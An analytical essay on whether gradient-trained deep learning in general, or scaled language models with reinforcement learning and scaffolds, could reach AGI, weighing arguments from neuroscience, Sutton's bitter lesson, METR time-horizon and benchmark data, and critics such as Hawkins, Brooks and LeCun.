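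In December 2025, LessWrong users discussed what to call the systems that AI companies build. One proposed "prosaic AI", but noted that every training technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. Another disliked the word because it has no connection to how the systems work, and did not want to end up writing about "the models previously known as prosaic". The first user suggested adding a date, as in "2025!Prosaic AI" or, for more precision, "2025-12-17!Prosaic AI".

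*A name for the things that AI companies are building* suggested "neuro-scaffold" instead. A neuro-scaffold has a neural core, which is a trained generative model, and a conventional program that turns the core's outputs into new prompts without waiting for a person. A coding agent qualifies, but a plain chatbot doesn't because a human writes each new prompt, even if a memory feature adds text to it. The name describes the software's design rather than whether the system really reasons, so people could settle most disputes about whether it applies by reading the code. The post recommended dropping the term when it no longer fitted the technology.

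Commenters objected that "scaffold" sounded temporary, or that the scaffold isn't the neural part. They suggested "harness" and "agentic LLM" instead, and one predicted that the name would never catch on. The name also wouldn't separate the two claims about AGI, because the neural core can be any generative model, however it was trained. Even a network trained on video could qualify. A date is more useful for separating the claims, provided someone also records the methods in use on that date.

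### What "LLM" covered in June 2026

The meaning of "language model" has changed too. In June 2026, after Byrnes updated his 2023 post, a LessWrong commenter complained that it was unclear whether his statements about the limits of LLMs referred to models in their original form or to models trained by reinforcement learning on many varied tasks. The commenter thought the original form hardly mattered, because anyone who expected language models to reach AGI was already assuming the extra training. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning took 20% of the computation for training current agents and might one day take 80% or 95%.

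Byrnes replied that RLVR was by then "thoroughly baked into the definition" of "LLM". He thought anyone in 2026 who discussed future progress in language models was talking about more and better RLVR as well as larger models and more data. He still doubted that such systems could take over the world, and thought LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus would agree.

The wider meaning made Byrnes's position riskier. In 2026 he was betting against text prediction and RLVR together, while a sceptic in 2020 was betting only against text prediction. He could have kept the old meaning and counted RLVR as the new idea that language models had needed. The wider meaning also makes the opposing claim, that language models will reach AGI, easier to satisfy.

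Other participants cared less about the label. One suspected that language models with more reinforcement learning would still lack some major ingredient, but feared that developers would find it quickly. Another expected fairly smooth progress from current models to dangerous AGI, with no sharp break to mark a new paradigm. Even if both were right about the danger, it would be unclear whether the final system would count as a language model, since gradual changes could still add up to a very different system.

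### Claims with a date attached

Fixing the date lets us compare each version with the leading systems since then. Some versions describe those systems better than others, but none has been confirmed, because AGI in the sense used here has not arrived.

| Version | Methods it covers | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claim, November 2016 | Large networks trained by gradient descent, with the architecture left open and reinforcement learning expected | The leading systems still fit |
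| Narrow claim, mid-2020 | A larger transformer trained only to predict text | The leading systems rely on later training that it excludes |
| Narrow claim, end of 2022 | The same, with tuning on human feedback | The leading systems also rely on RLVR |
| Narrow claim, end of 2026 | Text pretraining, human feedback, RLVR and scaffolds | Too recent to judge |

The broad claim has held up best, partly because it is less specific. It allows for so many methods that a decade of new architectures and training stages could hardly have contradicted it. Researchers could still have undermined it by abandoning gradient descent for something better, but they haven't.

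The 2020 and 2022 versions of the narrow claim were wrong about what developers would build. This doesn't show they were wrong about what the methods could do, because companies found cheaper ways to improve their models and never tested that. But people who held these versions can't take credit for the success of RLVR, because their versions didn't include it.

Even a date leaves some room for argument. In July 2020, Cotra wrote about rewarding a model for code that passes unit tests, so RLVR was an existing method that year if the date covers every idea in print, but not if it covers only what developers were already doing on a large scale. Christiano's 2016 post mentioned reinforcement learning in general, so a generous reader could date much of the present training method to that year. Counting only methods in actual use is better for testing a claim, because someone has nearly always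 suggested a successful invention before anyone makes it work.

Cotra's report addressed the same problem by first estimating the computation that training would require with 2020 algorithms, then adjusting separately for improvements in algorithms. Later readers can therefore tell whether a forecast was wrong about the starting methods, the rate of improvement or both.

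## Why deep learning in general might be enough

Four arguments support the broad claim, based on the brain, the history of AI research, deep learning's track record, and what a thoughtful person could have guessed in 1990.

### The brain as a working example

The human brain is generally intelligent, and it is a network of fairly simple units that learns largely by changing the strength of the connections between them. Supporters of the broad claim infer that an artificial network could be generally intelligent too, assuming that the differences between brains and artificial networks don't matter much. Critics dispute this assumption because brains may learn differently, and because they have a great deal of structure before they learn anything.

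Credit assignment is the problem of determining which connections to change, and in which direction, when a network makes a mistake. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks. According to *Local processors* (2026), researchers consider backpropagation biologically implausible because it needs return pathways that mirror the forward connections and has to carry error signals back across many layers. How the brain solves the problem is still unknown, according to *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*.

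A computer model of the cortex has weakened this objection. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated one population of cells that carries predictions and another that carries errors. The two streams run continuously in opposite directions between brain areas, so the model needs no separate backward pass. Each connection changes according to signals available locally. The model came close to backpropagation and learned a range of benchmark tasks. This shows that a cortex could learn in roughly this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether real ones do.

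Deep learning could be enough for general AI even if brains don't learn by gradient descent, because gradient descent might produce the same abilities in a different way. But in that case the brain would show only that a suitable network exists, not that gradient descent could find it.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raises the objection about innate structure in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He points out that spiders are ready to hunt at birth, that a colt can walk within hours, and that deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. One image system needed more than ten million labelled examples, and a child asking a question every second, day and night, would take about four months to collect as many. Zador concludes that much of what animals can do comes from evolution rather than learning. The genome is too small to list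 every connection in a brain, so it has to hold compact rules for the wiring, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck.

Developers could supply a substitute for evolution by designing the architecture or adding a long first stage of training, and both are compatible with the broad claim. In the experiments in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, networks whose starting weights came from a compressed "genome" started out performing better than networks with random weights, but then improved along the same path. Zador proposes the bottleneck as a way to improve artificial networks. His objection is therefore mainly about the computation required, since developers might have to repeat a good part of evolution's search and nobody knows how much that would take.

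### Hawkins's case against deep learning

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the research company Numenta, also starts from the brain but draws the opposite conclusion. In *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, an essay in Fast Company Middle East, he argues that brains and deep learning work on completely different principles, and that deep learning can't produce truly intelligent AI. A brain learns by moving. It predicts what it should sense after each movement and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. It also keeps track of where it sensed each thing, so its models have the same spatial structure as the world.

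Several of his complaints apply only to language models. He writes that ChatGPT can't look at a dog to check a claim that all dogs have purple fur, and that it couldn't learn whether there is life on Mars just by reading. But a gradient-trained network can also control a robot with cameras, and AlphaZero produced its own data by playing. Hawkins responds that deep learning is not meant for interacting with the world. Its intended use is weak evidence about what it can do, since the transformer, which ChatGPT uses, was first built for translation.

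His team has also built an alternative, which is a more serious challenge. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty, a system whose modules imitate the columns of the neocortex. Each module senses one small patch of an object at a time and stores what it senses at a location in a three-dimensional coordinate system, or reference frame. It forms a direct, local association between the feature and the location, without computing any gradient.

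Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects. It identified them with 98.6% accuracy in familiar orientations. After a single view of each object, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer with random starting weights and 1.3% for guessing. When learning the objects one at a time, Monty forgot very little, while a pretrained transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier ones. The pretrained transformer's training also took about 528 million times as many operations as Monty's.

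Most of that last gap comes from pretraining on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories, from which the transformer learned about far more than 77 objects. Monty started with a coordinate system well suited to solid objects. Its developers say the work is at an early stage and doesn't yet cover objects that move or are made of other objects. The results show that a different learning rule can beat gradient descent at a narrow task, but not that it would scale to language or mathematics, or that deep learning can't reach AGI. Clay and colleagues call their approach "complementary" and would leave tasks like predicting protein structures to deep learning.

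Other critics, such as Gary Marcus and the AI researcher François Chollet, think AGI will need explicit symbols or a search over programs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's position is less clear. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *QOTD*, quotes his view that deep learning has given us machines with impressive abilities but no intelligence, but someone could agree with this about existing machines and still expect later networks to do better.

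### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as anyone likes. If human thinking amounts to such a function, some network could reproduce it. This does not settle whether deep learning is enough, because a lookup table with an entry for every possible input could reproduce it too. For images of just 100 black or white pixels, the table would need 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, and it would give no answer for any image that nobody had entered.

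Training has to find the right weights from a limited number of examples. Zador illustrates the difficulty with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue it with 10, but consider the formula

f(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

The second term is zero when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the formula fits all four numbers whatever the value of c. At n = 5 it gives 10 + 24c, which is 10 if c is 0 and 42 if c is 4/3. Both values of c fit the examples, so to choose between them the learner needs a prior preference, called an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple formulas. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method does well on every possible problem, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes from them that learning is impossible without an inductive bias.

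Gradient descent may not reach the right function even if the data indicate it. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, restricts which functions a network can reach in training. It expresses doubt that end-to-end learning alone will discover exact algorithms or solutions that work on new kinds of data. It proposes designing better optimizers, which would still be deep learning.

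The theorems therefore don't show whether the biases of deep networks suit the tasks that AGI has to do, and no other theory does yet. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that researchers have no precise way to compare the biases of two architectures except by testing them, and choose between architectures largely by trial and error. For now, the evidence has to come from what networks have learned in practice.

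### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes the program by using more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. A machine that is a thousand times faster helps search and learning much more than it helps hand-written knowledge.

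His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also worked in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

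Only part of this history is evidence for deep learning. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, and the speech models of the 1970s were not neural networks. Sutton credits search and learning in general, so by his reasoning deep learning should lose to any method that makes better use of computation. The lesson counts more clearly against rivals that build in more structure. Monty, for instance, has three-dimensional space built in, and Sutton lists space and objects among the things researchers should leave for the machine to discover.

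The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the winning methods also depended on human design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People designed that feature, and Brooks estimated that learning it from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and label the training images. He concluded that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places.

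Brooks's leading example is weaker now, because convolutional networks have largely given way to methods with even less built-in structure, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes. His wider point still holds, because people design the transformers, select the text and write the automatic checkers for RLVR. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio go further and argue that reliable generalisation to unfamiliar situations requires inductive biases that scale alone doesn't supply.

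The broad claim is consistent with all of this. Engineers can build structure into a network and still train it by gradient descent, as they did with convolution. The need for human design would refute the claim only if engineers could not build some essential structure into such a network.

### One training method, many architectures

Convolutional networks made deep learning successful with images, and recurrent networks did the same for language. Deep reinforcement learning extended it to games and robot control. Transformers then replaced recurrent networks for text and spread to images. Whenever one design reached a limit, researchers got past it with a new architecture, loss function or source of data, and kept training by gradient descent. Supporters expect similar changes to overcome the remaining obstacles.

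Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may eventually fail at new tasks, as steam power did after a similar record of success, though he doesn't claim to know when. His November 2026 essay, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, recounts how steam pumped water out of mines from 1712, then powered factories, trains and ocean-going ships, and from 1884 drove turbines that generated electricity. After nearly two centuries of success, steam lost the competition to power cars and was the wrong technology for aeroplanes and rockets, though power stations still use it today.

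The comparison shows that past success doesn't guarantee future success, but it can't show that deep learning has a limit short of AGI. Engineers could calculate that a steam engine was too heavy for the power it gave an aeroplane, but nobody can do a similar calculation for neural networks. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) observed that physics explains why no tower or balloon will reach the moon, while the supposed limits of language models are only assumptions. He still expected some fundamental obstacle, but admitted that he had no idea what it would be.

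Gradient descent may also have lasted partly because so much money, software and specialised hardware now supports it. Rival methods have been tested at scale far less often. The range of tasks that models have learned through gradient descent, from playing Go to predicting protein structures, is better evidence for it than how long it has lasted.

### A guess from 1990

In his 2016 post on prosaic AGI, Christiano imagined forcing someone in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work. He thought that person could easily have given a probability of 10–20% to the group of methods Christiano had in mind, and could have given 20–40% if asked what prosaic AGI in particular would look like.

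If Christiano is right, the broad claim already had a substantial probability before the recent excitement, and later successes should raise it. Suppose the person in 1990 started at 15%, and the successes since then were twice as likely if these methods lead to AGI as if they don't. The odds would rise from 15:85 to 30:85, a probability of 26%. If the successes were five times as likely, the probability would be 47%. Christiano did not make this calculation.

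He imagined this person from 1990 after seeing how well neural networks had done, which weakens the argument. Zador recounts that symbolic AI dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, so many real researchers in 1990 might have rated neural networks much lower. Experts of that period also misjudged what their methods could do. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. An imagined guess can be a reason to take the broad claim seriously, but it adds little to the evidence from the systems themselves.

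### Could anything refute the broad claim?

The broad claim allows any architecture, any data and any loss, so it would rule out almost nothing if "gradient descent" covered every kind of successful learning. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that when an animal learns a task, its neurons must by definition have changed in a direction that reduced its errors. If that were enough to qualify as gradient descent, Monty and the brain would both count as deep learning, and the claim would be true of any AGI that learns.

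The claim is substantive only if gradient descent has its narrow technical meaning, where training computes or estimates a gradient and uses it to adjust the weights. Making random changes and keeping the ones that help also reduces errors, but it isn't gradient descent in this sense, and neither is Monty's learning method.

The broad claim concerns only what deep learning can do, so it could still be true if another method reached AGI first. It would be false if AGI required an ability that gradient-trained networks couldn't acquire with any realistic amount of data and computation. Proving this for every architecture would be very hard, because the proof would have to cover designs nobody has invented.

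Experiments could still make the claim very unlikely. The strongest evidence against it would be another kind of system learning a necessary ability with few resources, while many kinds of deep network stopped improving well short of that ability despite using far more. Monty's recognition scores don't meet this standard, because the pretrained transformer matched them. Monty's advantage in learning objects one at a time comes closer, but Leadholm and colleagues compared it with only one kind of network. If the first AGI combined a network with a symbolic component, engineers could also try replacing that component with another trained network, and repeated failure would count against the broad claim.

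Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, along with a result that would change their minds. Supporters of the broad claim could do the same by naming an ability they expect deep learning to reach, with a budget and a date. Otherwise they can answer every failure by pointing to an architecture that nobody has built yet.

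## Why scaled language models might be enough

The case for the narrow claim is a chain of steps:

- A network that predicts text well has to model much of what the text is about.
- As its loss falls, it can do more kinds of task.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then teaches skills that imitation can't.
- A scaffold supplies the memory and the means of acting that a frozen network lacks.
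- Nobody has yet measured a level at which the process stops.

A weak step early in the chain does not necessarily defeat the argument, because RLVR could teach a skill that text prediction missed. But the absence of a ceiling so far does not show that progress will continue all the way to AGI, as the narrow claim requires.

### Learning about the world from text

Suppose a web page shows a short computer program and then the number it prints. To give that number a high probability, a language model must either have memorised the page or work out what the program does. A network with billions of weights can't memorise trillions of tokens, so gradient descent tends to favour weights that compute the answer. Similarly, a good prediction of the next line in a chess commentary depends on the position on the board.

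Text prediction can produce a model of the world, but good predictions don't guarantee that this model is accurate. In 2022, according to *Transformer*, researchers trained an early GPT variant on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules, and its internal activity came to represent the board. In a more recent study, transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained nonsensical routes and impossible physics. A model like that might do well on ordinary trips but badly after a road closure.

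Low loss doesn't guarantee broad ability either. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) points out that even GPT-2, a small early model, seemed to predict the next token better than people do, yet it was far worse than people at real tasks. This may be because people are better at predicting the tokens that matter, while a model can get a low average loss mostly by predicting spelling and stock phrases. Still, larger models became more broadly capable as their loss fell.

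### What reinforcement learning added

Christiano expected in 2016 that training on reward would let networks surpass the people they imitate, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers a way to do this. If a model tries a thousand approaches to a problem and the automatic checker accepts one that nobody has written down, training makes the model more likely to use that approach.

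In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability across many models and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for all the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

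The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that setting in reinforcement learning. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so the speed-up may be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers started using more of it in the same few months that they let models write out their reasoning and spend more computation on each answer.

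These gains support the narrow claim, which includes RLVR, but they don't show that larger pretraining runs would have achieved the same.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks first, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

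P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures how difficult the work is, and agents often finish it several times faster than people. It doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

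In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing tenfold a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had estimated longer doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

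The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon would then become 12 or 62 hours.

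The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easier range can't explain the gains since March 2025, which all lie above it.

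Very long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. If two people each did fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to estimate the horizon precisely. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November, on different tasks, is close to Cotra's original guess.

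### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems. When its most difficult part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed to solve. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

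AI also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other results, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

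In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

No model could have copied these results from its training text, which is strong evidence that language models can go beyond imitation. It does not show whether any of the proofs needed a new concept. The models also built on human work. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

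Mathematics is also unusually well suited to present methods. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so developers can use it to reward valid proofs in training, and a model can use it to reject invalid ones while working. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal, checkable steps in 30 hours. Few professions have anything like a proof checker, so success in mathematics may be weak evidence of how soon models will be as good at management or historical research.

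### Work without an answer key

The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's result to be at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

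The rise shows that models are also improving at tasks that software can't grade. Still, the best model failed on almost 59% of the projects, and a client who couldn't predict the failures would have to inspect every project.

AI companies have begun to publish similar figures about their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents were helping the company's researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

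Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the famous trend. At 80% reliability, the horizons Naam inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google found. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The comparison is weaker because the longer horizons are extrapolated from a general index of ability, not measured by METR. But 80% success at about 12 minutes and the 46% success rate at two to four hours together suggest that success on real work falls only slowly as tasks get longer. The kind of task probably matters more than its length, and a model that handles longer tasks may still fail at the same kinds of work.

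METR expects this kind of gap. Its tasks are self-contained, while an employee's tasks often depend on earlier conversations and code that a newcomer wouldn't know. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when evaluators judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

METR added tasks that depend on judgement for its November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2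 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

These results are the best evidence against treating a 27-hour horizon as near-general ability, but they don't show that language models have stopped improving at such work. Researchers have measured performance on it for only a short time, so they can't yet tell whether the models are improving at it as quickly as at coding or much more slowly.

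### What more computation buys

"Scaling" can mean using more computation for pretraining, for reinforcement learning or for each answer. Their returns differ, so a limit on one doesn't necessarily limit the others.

#### Pretraining

Returns to pretraining are predictable but small. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues also shows what a larger budget buys. Training computation, C, grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. If developers balance the two in the best way, the avoidable loss, which is everything above E, follows

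L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the exponent is about −0.18, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Chinchilla's avoidable loss was about 0.156. A well-balanced model trained with ten times as much computation would have an avoidable loss of about 0.10, and one trained with a hundred times as much would have about 0.07.

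Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. They conservatively estimate that these trends, together with cheaper hardware and rising investment, increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. Small returns on compute can therefore still produce steady progress, as long as budgets keep growing.

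#### Reinforcement learning

RLVR can bring large gains quickly, as it did for DeepSeek's model in mathematics, but it needs more compute than pretraining for each piece of feedback. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, whereas in RLVR it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. If an agent's attempt takes many hours, the developer must pay for many hours of compute to get one result.

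Developers also started with little computation for reinforcement learning, which allowed it to grow unusually fast. Suppose a company's total training budget grows fourfold in a year while reinforcement learning goes from 1% of it to 50%. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 200-fold. If the budget grows fourfold again the next year, reinforcement learning can grow at most eightfold, even if it takes the whole budget. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore be temporary.

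Large increases in training haven't always brought sudden gains. Before 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress sped up, but there was no very large jump.

#### Computation for each answer

A model can also reason for longer or make several attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

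1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, sixteen attempts give it a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, and a hundred give it more than 99%. This is one reason models do so well at formal mathematics.

Without a checker, the system has to choose among its own answers. It can take the most common one, which raised the DeepSeek model's score on the AIME 2024 problems by almost nine percentage points, to 86.7%. But if 5% of the attempts are right and 30% share the same mistake, the most common answer will be wrong however many attempts the model makes. Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving, and the user has to pay for new ones on every problem.

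Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. They calculate that if the cost of computation falls by only a factor of four each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An expensive demonstration can therefore become an ordinary product even if the best models stop improving.

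### Will scaling run into a wall?

Critics expect language models to hit a limit, or "wall", and the most concrete candidate is the supply of text. Under the formula above, every tenfold increase in computation requires about three times as much text. If computation keeps growing fourfold a year, the amount of text the largest runs need will roughly double each year and be nearly 30 times as large after five years. People don't write new text nearly that fast.

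Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data that models generate by acting in simulations or the real world. RLVR already partly works this way, but good checkers exist mainly for mathematics and code. So the text shortage could still slow progress in fields where only human writing records how to do the work.

Better use of the existing text would also help. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data than language models. Yet neural networks seem roughly as efficient as people in some limited comparisons, such as learning from child-sized datasets, and nobody has a satisfactory explanation for the difference. A method that closed the gap would remove the text limit. It would support the narrow claim if it were a small refinement of pretraining, but only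 the broad one if it were a completely different training method.

Another common argument is that scaling brings diminishing returns. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. On this curve, ten times more training computation would add about 12 percentage points starting from 10^25 operations, about 3 from 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla treats a score of 90% as a rough stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to reach it.

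But no score can exceed 100%, so the curve for any test has to flatten as models approach full marks. Shukla based the curve on only two models and chose a shape that levels off at about 95%. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 can't rise much further either, though models haven't stopped getting better at mathematics. The evidence for a wall would be more convincing if progress slowed on a test where models still got most answers wrong.

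Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies to the general argument that every exponential trend must eventually flatten. This is true, but forecasters often expect the change too soon. In early 2026 a team from Wharton predicted that METR's trend would level off, and the next model to appear was well above their curve. For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, the essay suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. One version of this rule gives the chance that a trend of age T continues for at least another s years as

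T / (T + s)

If the era of scaling began in 2019, the trend has lasted seven years (T = 7), and the chance that it lasts another two is 7/9, or 78%. The rule is useful for answering claims that a trend is ending when no reason is given. It is much less useful against an argument based on a specific limit, such as the supply of text, and it can't be used to predict whether scaling will reach AGI before the trend ends.

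The most direct recent check on diminishing returns is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR examine unpublished evidence. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI ability was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, which could offset falling returns elsewhere. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

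People who run these companies are also unsure whether present methods are enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", according to Transformer. He gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If those ideas were new training stages for language models, the loose form of the narrow claim would still hold, but the strict form would be false.

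## LeCun's arguments against language models

Yann LeCun helped invent the convolutional network in the late 1980s. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, then left to found AMI Labs, which develops an alternative to language models. He told Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but that this will first take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". His own proposal, JEPA, consists of neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so if it led to AGI, the broad claim would be true.

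In a 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would never produce human-level AI. That rules out only a larger version of the present setup, but in a December 2025 podcast, *EP20* (2025), he was equally dismissive of adding synthetic data, human trainers and new variations on reinforcement learning. He therefore rejects the narrow claim as defined here, and probably its loose form too. He has money at stake, as do the companies he criticises. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) puts AMI Labs' funding at more than $1 billion.

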